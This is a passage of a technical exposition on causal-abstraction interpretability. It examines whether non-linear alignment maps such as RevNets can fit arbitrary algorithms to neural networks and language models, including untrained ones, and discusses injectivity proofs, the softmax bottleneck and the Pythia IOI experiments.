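Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar result that also holds for trained models. Their result is also stronger because it shows that the final vector at the last position alone identifies the whole prompt, whereas Sutter and colleagues consider the vectors at all positions of a layer together.

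Nikolaou and colleagues' argument uses real-analytic functions, such as polynomials and exponentials, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. If all the model's components are real-analytic, then for any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-position vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights at which this distance isn't zero. The settings that make the two vectors equal therefore have volume zero, and random initialisation almost surely avoids them.

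The starting weights from which training reaches a collision after any given number of steps also have volume zero. A step of gradient descent is a real-analytic function of the weights and is locally invertible outside a set of volume zero, so it can stretch or bend a region of weight space but can't flatten the region into a set of volume zero.

The result requires a finite vocabulary, a finite context length, step sizes between 0 and 1, and real-analytic activation functions such as tanh or GELU. ReLU doesn't qualify because of its kink at zero. One can also create collisions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding vector.

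Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models. They compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer. Their threshold for a collision was a distance of 10⁻⁶, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts with the smallest distances and appended each token in the vocabulary in turn. By their count this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they found no collisions. They also found none after reducing the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits.

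The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The theorem's proof relies on looking up the input from the hidden state, so this step is feasible in practice for ordinary runs.

### What a collision costs

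If two inputs share a hidden state, swaps can again distinguish some algorithms. Suppose the second activation of the XOR network were always 0. Inputs 00 and 11 would then share the hidden state (−1, 0), and 01 and 10 would share (1, 0). The network would still be correct on all four inputs.

Algorithm 1 stores a copy of a. With base 01, it outputs 1 if the source is 00 and 0 if the source is 11. The network must give the same output for both sources because they have the same hidden state. Under any alignment map, Algorithm 1 now matches the network on only 8 of the 16 combinations. Algorithm 2, which stores a AND b, can match on at most 11. An algorithm that stores a XOR b and outputs it unchanged can still match on all 16. A layer that has lost some information about the input can't match an algorithm that needs that information at that stage.

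Neither injectivity proof covers the small network in the hierarchical equality experiments. It is a multilayer perceptron, a plain feedforward network in which each layer replaces the previous vector instead of adding to it. With ReLU and real-valued inputs, such a network will normally have collisions. If an activation in the first hidden layer is negative, we can change the input so that only this activation changes and stays negative. ReLU maps both values to zero, so the next layer is exactly the same as before.

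Sutter and colleagues looked for collisions among 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found none. But random sampling would almost never reveal a collision of this kind, because two inputs would have to differ in exactly the right direction.

The distances they measured are more informative. In the third layer, the closest pair of hidden states with the same values of v1 and v2 was about 0.00033 apart. The closest pair that differed in v1 or v2 was about 0.015 apart, some 45 times as far. The closest pair of inputs was 0.085 apart. By the third layer, the network has therefore pushed some inputs with the same v1 and v2 very close together, and a map that recovers x1 from this layer has to magnify the differences between them.

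### Output-surjectivity

The output layer of a network gives each possible output a score, usually the dot product of the last hidden state with a weight vector for that output, and the network picks the output with the highest score. A language model may have tens of thousands of outputs and far fewer neurons in its last hidden layer. This mismatch, which researchers call the softmax bottleneck, can prevent some outputs from ever getting the highest score.

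Two neurons and four outputs are enough to see why. Let the outputs' weight vectors be

A: (2, 0)

B: (−1, 2)

C: (−1, −2)

D: (0, 0)

The vectors for A, B and C add up to zero, so their scores also add up to zero for every hidden state. At least one of these scores is therefore zero or higher. D always scores zero, so it can tie for the highest score but never have the highest score alone.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched for such outputs in 7 language models and 143 translation models. They found some in 13 of the translation models and none in the language models. The affected tokens were rare and noisy. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a reason to consider their assumption realistic.

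However, the search covers only the output layer, while the theorem requires every output to be reachable from every layer. Grivas and colleagues note that if the output layer also adds a constant to each score, some outputs may score highest only for hidden states that the earlier layers cannot produce.

For most tasks, this assumption holds for any network that solves the task. If the network gives an output on some ordinary input, that input's hidden state leads to the output from every layer, and a network that solves the task gives every output the task requires. In hierarchical equality, these are True and False. The assumption therefore matters only when a swap makes the algorithm give an output that no ordinary input has. For example, an algorithm might output an error code whenever v doesn't fit the rest of the input. If no hidden state produces the error code, the map fails on exactly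 those swaps, but in a single layer it can still be right on all the others.

### Room for the variables

The matching-order assumption limits how large an algorithm can be. With one neuron left over in each layer, three hidden layers of 16 neurons have room for at most 45 inner variables. A chain in which each variable depends on the previous one needs one layer per variable, so it can have at most three variables.

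An algorithm that adds ten numbers one at a time, with a variable for every running total, doesn't fit into such a network, but a coarser version that stores only the totals after three, six and nine numbers does. A network too small for a detailed description of a computation may therefore still have room for a simpler one. Sutter and colleagues expect most reasonable algorithms to fit into today's large networks.

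This is the only assumption that compares the algorithm's internal structure with the network's, and it compares only width and depth. It doesn't limit how much information a neuron can hold. A variable with a million possible values takes up one coordinate, just as a True/False variable does, because a single real number can encode any value from a countable set.

### Solving the task

The correctness assumption restricts the theorem to algorithms with the same input-output function as the network. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how well a map could match an untrained network that fails the task to an algorithm that solves it.

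Read strictly, the assumption excludes even the trained networks in the hierarchical equality experiments. Suppose x1 equals x2, and x3 differs from x4, so the correct output is False. If the network gives False strictly the highest probability, it also does so for all sufficiently similar inputs, because it is continuous. But changing x1 alone, however slightly, makes the correct output True. A continuous network can therefore be right on all real-valued inputs only by relying on exact ties between output probabilities. The networks of Sutter and colleagues reach more than 99% accuracy on randomly drawn inputs, which rarely include values that are almost but not exactly equal.

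If the network fails the task, IIA drops very little, and for a single layer we can calculate the drop exactly. When the source and the base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the network produces its usual output, right or wrong, under any map. In all other swaps, the construction can place the mixed state at a point where the network outputs the algorithm's answer.

Suppose there are n equally likely inputs, and we draw the source and the base independently. They coincide with probability 1/n. If the network's ordinary accuracy is p, it is wrong in a share 1 − p of these cases, so

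highest possible IIA = 1 − (1 − p)/n

This formula still assumes that the layer is input-injective and output-surjective. For example, if the hidden states of the XOR network are changed to (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the network outputs a. It is right on two of the four inputs, which is no better than guessing. A suitable map still gets all 12 mixed cases right, for both Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2. Adding the two unmixed cases that the network gets right brings the total to 14 out of 16, or 87.5%.

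The ceiling rises quickly with the number of inputs. For a network at 50% accuracy, it is 99.4% with 81 inputs and 99.95% with 1,000. If a swap takes two variables from two independent sources, the network is forced to give its own answer only when both sources match the base, and the penalty shrinks from (1 − p)/n to (1 − p)/n². If the researcher never draws the same input as source and base, the penalty disappears. A network that can't do the task at all can therefore have a high IIA, so its accuracy without interventions needs to be reported separately, as Sutter and colleagues do.

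### Does the map have to jump?

With finitely many inputs, the map can be a diffeomorphism, a smooth function with a smooth inverse. Michor and Vizman proved in *n-transitivity of certain diffeomorphism groups* that such functions can carry finitely many points to any distinct targets, in ordinary space of two or more dimensions and in many other spaces. The proof in *Homology stability for symmetric diffeomorphism and mapping class groups* (2015) moves the points one at a time, along paths that avoid the others. The function can leave everything outside a bounded region unchanged, as *On the transitivity of the group of orbifold diffeomorphisms* (2019) notes.

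This would be impossible on a line, because a continuous invertible function either keeps all the points in order or reverses them. But a layer with a variable always has at least two neurons, since it needs a spare one.

The smooth map can also have a simple form. A coupling layer leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a change to the others, for example a number to add. To undo this, compute the same number again and subtract it. In the original XOR network, four such steps carry each of the 16 hidden states (x, y) to its latent vector (i, j), for either algorithm:

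1. Add 10y to x. All 16 points now have different values of x.
2. Add F(x) to y, where F is a smooth function chosen so that each point's y becomes 10i + j.
3. Add G(y) to x, where G is a smooth function chosen so that each point's x becomes i.
4. Subtract 10x from y, which leaves j.

Under the map for Algorithm 1, for example, the hidden state (−2, 0) corresponds to the latent vector (3, 2). The first step leaves the hidden state unchanged, and the others take it to (−2, 32), (3, 32) and then (3, 2). F and G each need to pass through only 16 prescribed points, which a smooth function can always do.

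More general results exist for networks made of coupling layers. *Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators* (2020) and an extended version, *Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks* (2022), show that these networks can approximate a large class of diffeomorphisms. Conversely, *Universality of parametric Coupling Flows over parametric diffeomorphisms* (2022) notes that the maps these networks produce are always diffeomorphisms. A close enough approximation is enough for the swap test with finitely many inputs, because a mixed state only has to land in the region where the network gives the right output.

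With infinitely many inputs, continuity can be a restriction. No continuous function can give every point of a 16-dimensional box a different real number. In the construction for real-valued hierarchical equality, each coordinate identifies the whole hidden state, so the map can't be continuous, although a different kind of map might be. Language models with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length have only finitely many inputs, so this restriction doesn't apply to them.

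### How much the map has to store

A smooth map may still have to bend sharply. In the XOR example, F has to add 32 to the second coordinate of (−2, 0) but only 11 to that of (−1, 0), the hidden state for input 00. These points are only 1 apart, so F must have a slope of at least 21 in absolute value somewhere between them. With more inputs, F has to treat many more points separately.

One variable and n inputs require n(n − 1) placements of mixed states, which is 12 for the XOR network, 6,480 for 81 inputs, and 999,000 for 1,000 inputs. If the task has two possible outputs, an algorithm could specify either one for each placement, so 2^(n(n − 1)) algorithms compute the same function. For XOR, these are the 4,096 table algorithms. Any two of these algorithms disagree on at least one swap, so a single map can match at most one of them perfectly for a given network.

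A family of maps with a fixed number of parameters therefore can't cover all the algorithms once n is large enough. A map with P parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2³²ᴾ possible settings, so covering every algorithm takes at least n(n − 1)/32 parameters. The minimum is only 203 for 81 inputs, but it is about 31,000 for 1,000 inputs and about 51 billion for 1,280,000.

Most of these algorithms are arbitrary tables that nobody would propose as an explanation. Researchers test algorithms that follow short rules, and a short rule may need far fewer parameters than a table of the same size. So we can't tell from the parameter count whether a map of moderate size will fit a particular wrong algorithm.

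## Experiments on small networks with known tasks

The proof shows that an alignment map exists, but not that gradient descent can find one. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues repeated the 2023 DAS experiments on hierarchical equality and added a non-linear map. The map had to be flexible and stay invertible whatever parameters it learned.

They chose the reversible residual network, or RevNet, which Gomez, Ren and colleagues introduced in *The Reversible Residual Network* (2017) to save memory. Training an image classifier normally requires storing every layer's activations, but a RevNet can recompute most of them from the layer above.

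### A map that runs backwards

A RevNet is a stack of blocks. Each block splits its input vector into two halves, s and t, and computes

s′ = s + F(t)

t′ = t + G(s′)

F and G are small neural networks, and training the map means adjusting their weights. To undo a block, subtract the same quantities in reverse order:

t = t′ − G(s′)

s = s′ − F(t)

F and G themselves don't have to be invertible, because each is only ever computed again from a half that is already known.

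Suppose each half is a single number, F(t) is t², and G(s′) is 3 × max(0, s′ − 4). For the hidden state (1, −2), s′ is 1 + 4 = 5 and t′ is −2 + 3 = 1, so the latent coordinates are (5, 1). In the reverse direction, G(5) is 3, which gives t = 1 − 3 = −2. Then F(−2) is 4, which gives s = 5 − 4 = 1. This recovers the original hidden state even though F gives 2 and −2 the same value.

The next swap uses this state as the base and (3, 0) as the source, whose latent coordinates are also (3, 0). Replacing the base's first latent coordinate with the source's gives (3, 1), which the inverse turns into the mixed state (2, 1). The swap moves the base state by 3.16, although the base and the source are only 2.83 apart. An orthogonal map can't do this, because a projection of the difference between two states can't be longer than the difference itself.

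Each RevNet block consists of two additive coupling steps. Gomez and colleagues note that an earlier design built from such steps could represent only volume-preserving functions. The same is true of a RevNet, which can stretch the space in one direction only by squeezing it in another. This is a weak restriction for the swap test, because the four steps that fitted the XOR network to either of two algorithms were all additions or subtractions of this kind.

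In the main experiments on hierarchical equality, the RevNet has ten blocks and a hidden size of 16. If F and G each have one hidden layer of width 16, the map has about 5,600 parameters, compared with 120 angles for a rotation of the same layer.

### Hierarchical equality

Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each on about a million examples, then froze it. They tested three algorithms: one that computes both equalities, one that computes only the left equality, and one that copies x1, which they call the identity of first argument.

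For each algorithm, the experiments used 1,280,000 swaps to train the map, 10,000 to decide when to stop, and 10,000 to test it. The inputs were sampled so that each equality held half the time. For the algorithm with two variables, a third of the swaps replaced the left equality, a third replaced the right one, and a third replaced both. The identity map has nothing to train, so a greedy search added one neuron at a time to each variable's group.

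Every experiment used ten random seeds, and the plots show the best run along with the mean and a 95% confidence interval. The best run is a reasonable way to judge whether a good map exists, but it overstates how reliably a single search will find one. Sampling noise adds little to the best score, since the standard error of a score on 10,000 swaps is at most half a percentage point.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the scores of the two equality algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as they had in the 2023 study. With RevNets, both algorithms had near-perfect scores in every layer. The score for the identity of the first argument stayed at about 50% under all three kinds of map.

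### Why linear maps fail in the third layer

Sutter and colleagues take the drop to mean that information in deeper layers is hard to manipulate linearly. A more specific reason is that, as they define the network, the third hidden layer feeds directly into the output scores, with no further non-linearity. So the answer is True if a certain weighted sum of the 16 activations is positive, and False if it is negative.

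After a linear swap, this sum splits into a part that depends only on the base and a part that depends only on the source. Take two bases, one with v2 True and one with v2 False, and call their parts b(T) and b(F). Take two sources, one with v1 True and one with v1 False, and call their parts s(T) and s(F). If v1 comes from the source, the algorithm's output is True when the two values match, so a perfect map needs

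b(T) + s(T) > 0 and b(F) + s(F) > 0

b(T) + s(F) < 0 and b(F) + s(T) < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second. That total would have to be both positive and negative, so at least one of the four swaps must fail. If all four combinations are equally common and the base and source are independent, no linear map, orthogonal or not, can score above 75%. The same argument applies to swaps of v2 and to swaps of both variables.

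Even if the network stored v1 and v2 in two separate neurons, the linear score in this layer would have the same limit, because comparing them takes a non-linear step and none remain. A low linear score here therefore doesn't show that the network has scrambled v1 and v2. When a RevNet scores near 100% in this layer, the comparison after a swap has to happen inside the RevNet.

### Two of the algorithms are not rivals

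These two algorithms are compatible, so near-perfect scores for both don't directly demonstrate the theorem. Any swap of v1 in the left-equality algorithm is also a swap in the algorithm with both equalities, and it gives the same output. If we have a perfect map for both equalities, we can therefore turn it into a perfect map for the left equality alone by relabeling v2's block as unassigned.

Only the identity-of-first-argument algorithm gives different outputs when its variable is swapped, and no map in the study fits it to the trained network. The hierarchical equality results therefore include no case of one trained network matching two conflicting algorithms.

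The experiments show that a high score with a non-linear map doesn't depend much on what the network has learned. On networks with random weights, the most complex RevNet scored over 80% for the algorithm with both equalities. That figure is the best of five seeds, for swaps in the first layer with eight latent coordinates per variable. During training, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

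With a single RevNet block as the alignment map on the trained network, the mean score over five seeds rose with the map's hidden size and with the number of latent coordinates given to each variable. At eight coordinates each, v1 and v2 fill the 16-neuron layer and leave no room for the unassigned block that the theorem requires. The algorithm with both equalities can do without that block because v1 and v2 alone determine its output.

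In untrained networks, Sutter and colleagues found good maps more easily for later layers. A likely reason is that a mixed state in the third layer only has to fall on the right side of a flat boundary, while one in the first layer still has to pass through two random layers before the output.

### The algorithm that no map could fit

The score of about 50% for "identity of first argument" appears to contradict the theorem. In a swap of x1, the correct output depends on whether the source's x1 equals the base's x2, so the map has to carry over all four numbers that make up x1, not just whether the source's own pair matched.

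Sutter and colleagues argue against the explanation that the network has erased x1, because they found no collisions among 1,280,000 samples. When they trained the RevNet on all 1,280,000 swaps, even its training score never exceeded 55%, but with only 1,000 swaps it rose above 99%. They conclude that the RevNet probably lacks the capacity to fit the very complicated function that the proof describes.

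The score on 1,000 swaps is weak evidence that the map had found x1, because a map with thousands of parameters can memorise 1,000 arbitrary True/False answers. The full training set has 1,280,000 answers. The map's 5,600 parameters, at 32 bits each, hold only about 180,000 bits, which is too few to memorise that many arbitrary answers, so the map has to find a rule.

This may be difficult because the hidden states are so close together. On average over ten seeds, the closest inputs were 0.085 apart, but the closest hidden states in the first layer were only 0.00057 apart. The closest first-layer states with different values of v1 or v2 were 0.011 apart.

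Most of the squeezing seen in the third layer has therefore already happened in the first, which is just the input multiplied by a matrix. Solving the task requires the differences x1 − x2 and x3 − x4 but not the sum x1 + x2, so the network can shrink that sum almost to nothing. Recovering x1 requires both the sum and the difference, so a map has to magnify the sum again, by a factor of roughly 150 in the worst direction.

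This result doesn't require a complicated alignment map. If the map for the first layer multiplies the hidden state by the inverse of the network's first matrix, the latent coordinates are the original 16 input numbers, four of which represent x1. Replacing the base input's four x1 values with the source's and mapping back produces exactly the hidden state for an input with the source's x1 and the base's x2, x3 and x4. The network then processes that state as it would in an ordinary run, where its answers are correct more than 99% of the time. This only requires the matrix to have an inverse, which nearly every square matrix does.

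At the first layer, a linear map fits this algorithm almost perfectly. Linear DAS can't use that map because it allows only orthogonal ones. If the network computes x1 − x2, then x1 and x2 move the hidden state in nearly opposite directions, so an orthogonal swap that carries over x1 also carries over much of x2. Coupling steps aren't limited to orthogonal maps, and enough of them with linear F and G can build the required map. The volume restriction doesn't matter because rescaling the latent coordinates doesn't change the result of a swap.

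The failure at this layer may therefore be due more to the search than to capacity. Sutter and colleagues stopped training a map after five epochs (1,000 steps at their batch size) without an improvement of at least 0.001. In one of their language-model experiments, the loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps before suddenly dropping, so a search that stops after 1,000 flat steps could miss a good map. Rounding errors may also contribute. Gomez and colleagues found noticeable numerical errors when they ran RevNets backwards in 32-bit arithmetic, although these didn't significantly affect their final results. A map that magnifies small differences will also magnify such errors.

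The second and third layers are harder to judge because ReLU may have removed part of the information about x1, even though the search found no collisions. The RevNets fit this algorithm to some extent during the first half of the network's training, especially in the third layer, but the fit weakened in the second half. This would make sense if the network gradually discards or compresses information the task doesn't need.

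It is odd that this was the algorithm that failed. "Copy x1, then do everything else" fairly describes the start of almost any computation on x1, including one that later computes both equalities. A network can implement this algorithm in an early layer and the equalities in a later one.

### A task with real rivals

Sutter and colleagues also studied a task based on the distributive law of logic. The input has six objects, and the correct output is

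(x1 == x2 AND x3 == x4) OR (x3 == x4 AND x5 == x6)

Write left, middle and right for the three equalities. The first algorithm, And-Or-And, follows the formula as written:

v1 = left AND middle

v2 = middle AND right

output = v1 OR v2

The other, And-Or, takes out the common factor:

w1 = middle

w2 = left OR right

output = w1 AND w2

Neither algorithm is a coarser version of the other. Suppose that only the left equality holds on one base input and no equality holds on another. Then v1 and v2 are False for both inputs, but setting w1 to True makes And-Or output True for the first and False for the second. A layer that stored only v1 and v2 would have the same hidden state for both inputs, so no map could match it to And-Or.

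The reverse also holds. If the middle equality is True and exactly one of the others is, then w1 and w2 are both True. Forcing v1 to False then gives False if the left equality held and True if the right one did. A layer that stored only w1 and w2 could not tell these cases apart.

The networks for this task have three hidden layers of 24 neurons, and all reached 100% accuracy. In the best of ten runs, RevNets with ten blocks had almost perfect scores for both algorithms in every layer. These two algorithms are incompatible, a conflict that did not appear in the hierarchical equality task. On untrained networks, RevNets often scored above 80%.

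More restricted maps gave conflicting answers about which algorithm the trained networks use. Linear maps favoured And-Or, especially in the later layers, where the score for And-Or-And fell towards 50%. RevNets with a single block favoured And-Or-And. Averaged over five seeds, their score for And-Or-And was nearly perfect even with a hidden size of 4, while And-Or never reached a perfect score in the second layer at any hidden size. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the networks may encode the variables of And-Or-And in a simple way early in training and in a non-linear way later, since the linear score for And-Or-And in the last two layers rose early in training and then declined. Nobody knows which algorithm these networks use, so we can't tell which kind of map gave the better answer.

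### Networks trained to run one algorithm

To get networks whose algorithm was known, Sutter and colleagues used a 2022 method from Geiger and colleagues that keeps the alignment map fixed and trains the network, the reverse of DAS. They assigned 12 of the 24 neurons in the second layer to each variable of And-Or-And. A quarter of the training examples were ordinary runs, and the rest were split equally among swaps of v1, swaps of v2 and swaps of both. The network learned to give the algorithm's output in all of these cases. They trained other networks in the same way to run And-Or.

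They then froze the networks and searched for maps for both algorithms as before. The scores below are for the second layer, where they had trained the networks to represent the variables. These scores are approximate and come from charts that show the best of ten runs and mark the means.

| Network trained to run | Algorithm tested | Identity and linear maps | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 100% | near 100% |
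| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 75% | near 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 65% | about 100% |

In both cases, with identity and linear maps, the algorithm that the network was trained to run scores higher than the wrong one. A swap that never changed the output would score 50%, because the sampling made the correct output change in half of all swaps. The wrong algorithm still scores well above that, and can score 75%. With RevNets, the gap between the two algorithms almost disappears for the first network and disappears completely for the second.

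These networks are a favourable test for linear maps because training put each variable into its own group of neurons, an arrangement that identity and linear maps can find. The results confirm that such maps can distinguish the two algorithms when the variables are stored this way. A network that stored the same variables along a curve might run And-Or-And just as faithfully and still get a low linear score.

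The RevNet scores high for the wrong algorithm even though v1 and v2 don't contain enough information to run And-Or. When the middle equality is False, both variables are False, whatever the left and right equalities are. But if a swap then sets the middle equality to True, And-Or's answer depends on whether the left or right equality holds. The near-perfect score on unseen swaps means the second layer must still contain traces of these two equalities. The network's own output doesn't depend on the traces, since it follows v1 and v2 in nearly every swap it was trained on. The RevNet can extract them, combine them with the middle equality from the source, and produce a hidden state from which the remaining layers compute And-Or's answer.

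## Experiments on language models, trained and untrained

The networks in these experiments had at most 72 hidden neurons each. Sutter and colleagues also searched for alignment maps in language models, including untrained models with random weights.

### Juana, Kristi and the mango

The task is indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test case in interpretability research. A typical input is

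Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to

and the correct continuation is "Juana". Kristi is the one giving, so the mango must go to the other person, who is the indirect object. If the second sentence were "Juana gave it to", the answer would be "Kristi".

Call the first name A and the second name B. Counting the answer, the names in the printed example come in the order A, B, B, A. In the other version they come in the order A, B, A, B. The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the pattern:

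v = ABAB or ABBA

output = B if v is ABAB, A if v is ABBA

The last step reads the two names from the input, so a swap takes only the pattern from the source, and the output is always one of the base's names. For example, the base could be the sentence about Juana and Kristi, which is ABBA, and the source could be "Friends Tom and Anna found a coin at the park. Tom gave it to", which is ABAB. After the swap, the algorithm outputs the base's second name, "Kristi". If the source were also ABBA, v would keep its value and the output would remain "Juana".

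Sutter and colleagues restrict the possible outputs to the first tokens of the two names, so the model only has to rank one name above the other, and guessing gives an IIA of 50%. This lets them score an untrained model, which would hardly ever produce either name if it chose from its whole vocabulary.

The experiment tests whether an algorithm for IOI can match a model that can't do IOI. It used only this one algorithm, so it can't show that a language model matches two conflicting ones, as the distributive-law networks did.

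### Models and maps

Pythia is a family of open language models with published checkpoints from many stages of training. Sutter and colleagues used the versions with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and swapped coordinates in the middle layer (layer 12 in the 410M model). They gave v half of the latent coordinates and left the other half unassigned. In the 410M model, each token's vector has 1,024 entries, so 512 coordinates were available to carry one bit.

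Each map was trained for two epochs of a million swaps. The non-linear maps were again RevNets, with a hidden size of 64 and up to eight blocks. If F and G each have one hidden layer of that width, a RevNet for the 410M model has about 132,000 parameters with one block, 529,000 with four, and 1,058,000 with eight. The linear map, a rotation of a 1,024-entry vector, has about 524,000 adjustable angles, so a four-block RevNet is about the same size and a one-block RevNet is about a quarter of the size. If RevNets of either size beat the linear map, the number of parameters can't be the reason.

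### Perfect scores without training

Only the 160M and 410M models learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes. In their abstract, they report 100% alignment for untrained models, whose weights are random.

A near-perfect map is expected to exist, because a model's failure at the task barely lowers the highest possible IIA and the injectivity proof for transformers covers random weights. The experiment also shows that gradient descent can find such a map, and that the map works on sentences outside its training data.

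A perfect score also means that v's coordinates carry more than the pattern. Suppose they held the pattern and nothing else. Whenever the base and the source had the same pattern, the swap would replace these coordinates with identical values. The hidden state would stay the same, and the model would give its ordinary answer, which for an untrained model is right about half the time. If half of the swaps pair sentences with the same pattern, the highest possible IIA would be

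½ × 50% + ½ × 100% = 75%

To get from 75% to 100%, the map has to correct the model's wrong answers in swaps that leave the algorithm's variable unchanged. It can do this only if v's coordinates differ between sentences with the same pattern.

The two small models, 31M and 70M, had lower IIA when fully trained than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models may saturate late in training, which makes their hidden states highly anisotropic, with the vectors for different inputs all pointing in nearly the same direction. The differences between inputs are then small compared with what the vectors have in common, and harder for a map to use. The scores fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Since random weights scored higher than trained ones, a higher IIA can't be taken as a sign of a more capable model.

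### The 410M model during training

The 410M model starts improving at IOI around training step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different sizes on checkpoints from before and after that point.

| Alignment map | IIA over the model's training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, eight blocks | near-perfect at every checkpoint, including random weights |
| RevNet, four blocks | similar, but with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
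| RevNet, one or two blocks | perfect only later in training |
| Linear | close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The eight-block map's scores alone don't show when the model learned the task, or whether it ever did. The smaller RevNets' scores do change during training, because the map needed for a perfect score becomes simpler. The kind of function also matters more than its size, since the four-block RevNet has about as many parameters as the rotation but fits early checkpoints that the rotation can't.

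Sutter and colleagues think the dip at step 1,000 may come from the model over-fitting to unigram statistics, meaning that it predicts tokens mainly by how common they are. Such a model mostly ignores the context, and with it the hidden state, when it chooses an output. An alignment map can influence the output only through the hidden state, so it would have less effect. But the eight-block map is near-perfect at the same checkpoint, so the hidden state must still have enough influence on which name ranks higher, even if a smaller map has trouble using it.

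The linear scores roughly follow the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues write that this might lead one to favour the linear representation hypothesis for this task, but that they can't formalise this intuition. They also note that the linear map sometimes scores higher than the model, so it too may be learning part of the task.

Some of this agreement would appear for any map that carries little besides the pattern. When the base and the source share a pattern, such a map leaves the model's answer almost unchanged, whether it is right or wrong. If the model's accuracy is p and half of the swaps are of this kind, its IIA can't be much higher than (1 + p)/2. This limit is 75% for a model that guesses and 100% for a model that makes no mistakes. IIA should therefore rise with accuracy when the map has little freedom to correct the model's answers, which makes the rise weaker evidence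 about how the model encodes the pattern.

### New names

In the main experiments, the training and evaluation data use the same names but share no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410M model, again at layer 12, but trained the map on one set of names and evaluated it on a completely different set.

Sutter and colleagues could no longer find an alignment when the model had random weights, even with complex maps. The non-linear map still reached perfect IIA on the fully trained model, and the linear map scored reasonably high. In their main text, they describe the outcome simply as a failure of the learned map to generalise, but their detailed results show this failure only for the untrained model.

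The untrained model fails because of how a transformer handles names. Each token has an input vector, which represents it in the model's input, and an output vector, which determines its score as a possible next token. In the architecture as Sutter and colleagues define it, these vectors come from two separate matrices. Both matrices are random before training, so the input vector for "Juana" gives no information about its output vector.

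To make an untrained model answer "Juana", the map has to produce a hidden state that the remaining random layers turn into a high score for that particular output vector. It can learn this from training swaps in which "Juana" is a possible answer, and what it learns also applies to new sentences about Juana. This is why the map still works on new sentences with old names. Swaps about Tom and Anna contain almost no information about Juana's output vector, so the map can do little better than chance on an unfamiliar name.

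A trained model that solves IOI has already learned to connect the two vectors. It can read a name in the context and raise that name's output score, including for names the map was not trained on. The map only needs to change which of the two names the model picks, so a map trained on one set of names can work on another.

Even with a non-linear map, the disjoint-names test separates a trained model from an untrained one, which the original data split couldn't do. But the result covers one task and one model size, and doesn't include a rival algorithm. A wrong algorithm that also relied on the trained model's ability to copy names might pass the same test.

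### Searches that nearly failed

Pythia models also exist in versions that differ only in the random seed used in training. Sutter and colleagues tried five seeds of the 410M model. One never learned IOI. Another learned it, but even complex maps couldn't align it with the algorithm. The other three learned the task and reached perfect alignment.

The seed that failed to align is odd, because that model solves the task, while models that can't solve it align perfectly. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to poor training of the map, since limited computing power kept them from tuning the search extensively. The Pythia experiments took about 30 hours in total on a single graphics processor.

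The training curves support this explanation. For the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Sutter and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network makes no visible progress for a long time and then improves abruptly. The run lasted two epochs, or about 7,800 steps at 256 swaps per step, so the drop came in the last quarter. If they had stopped after one and a half epochs, they would have concluded that this model couldn't be aligned.

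A failed search is therefore poor evidence that no map exists. Failure is expected anyway for the untrained model with new names, because the map has no way to learn the new output vectors. That reason doesn't apply to the resistant seed, where a longer or better-tuned search might well succeed.

Sutter and colleagues also call two changes crucial for convergence in the 31M and 70M models: 64-bit arithmetic and a learning rate ten times higher than for the larger models. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits, versus about 7 for a 32-bit number. The extra digits may only have helped gradient descent converge. But if the finished maps also depend on them, the maps rely on differences between hidden states that would vanish at the lower precision people normally use to run such models.

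### Non-linear training on larger models

Other researchers have since applied DAS with added non-linear functions to larger language models. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition, part of which was to locate an algorithm's variables inside language models. Entries to this part were scored by IIA, called faithfulness in the paper. One team entered, with two extensions of DAS.

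The more elaborate extension passes the features x through a small network while the map is training:

h = GeLU(W₁x)

new features = tanh(W₂h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, GeLU is a common activation function, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The simpler extension leaves out the small network and applies only tanh.

Several of the tested variables come from questions about cities. Given "Paris is on the continent of", for example, a swap should carry over the continent of another city without changing the country or the language. Two other variables are the carried 1 in two-digit addition and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The scores below are percentages for the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, a model about 20 times the size of the largest Pythia model in the IOI tests.

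| Variable | DAS | With tanh only | With small network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Country | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| Language | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| Carried 1 | 65 | 65 | not submitted |
| Answer position | 91 | not submitted | 94 |

The gains on the city questions are large, and with 1,000 test prompts they are unlikely to be noise. The gain on answer position is much less certain, because that test has only 50 questions and each one is worth two percentage points. For the carried 1, adding tanh makes no difference. The small network gives no advantage over tanh alone on the city questions, so the extra flexibility doesn't seem to have caused the gains.

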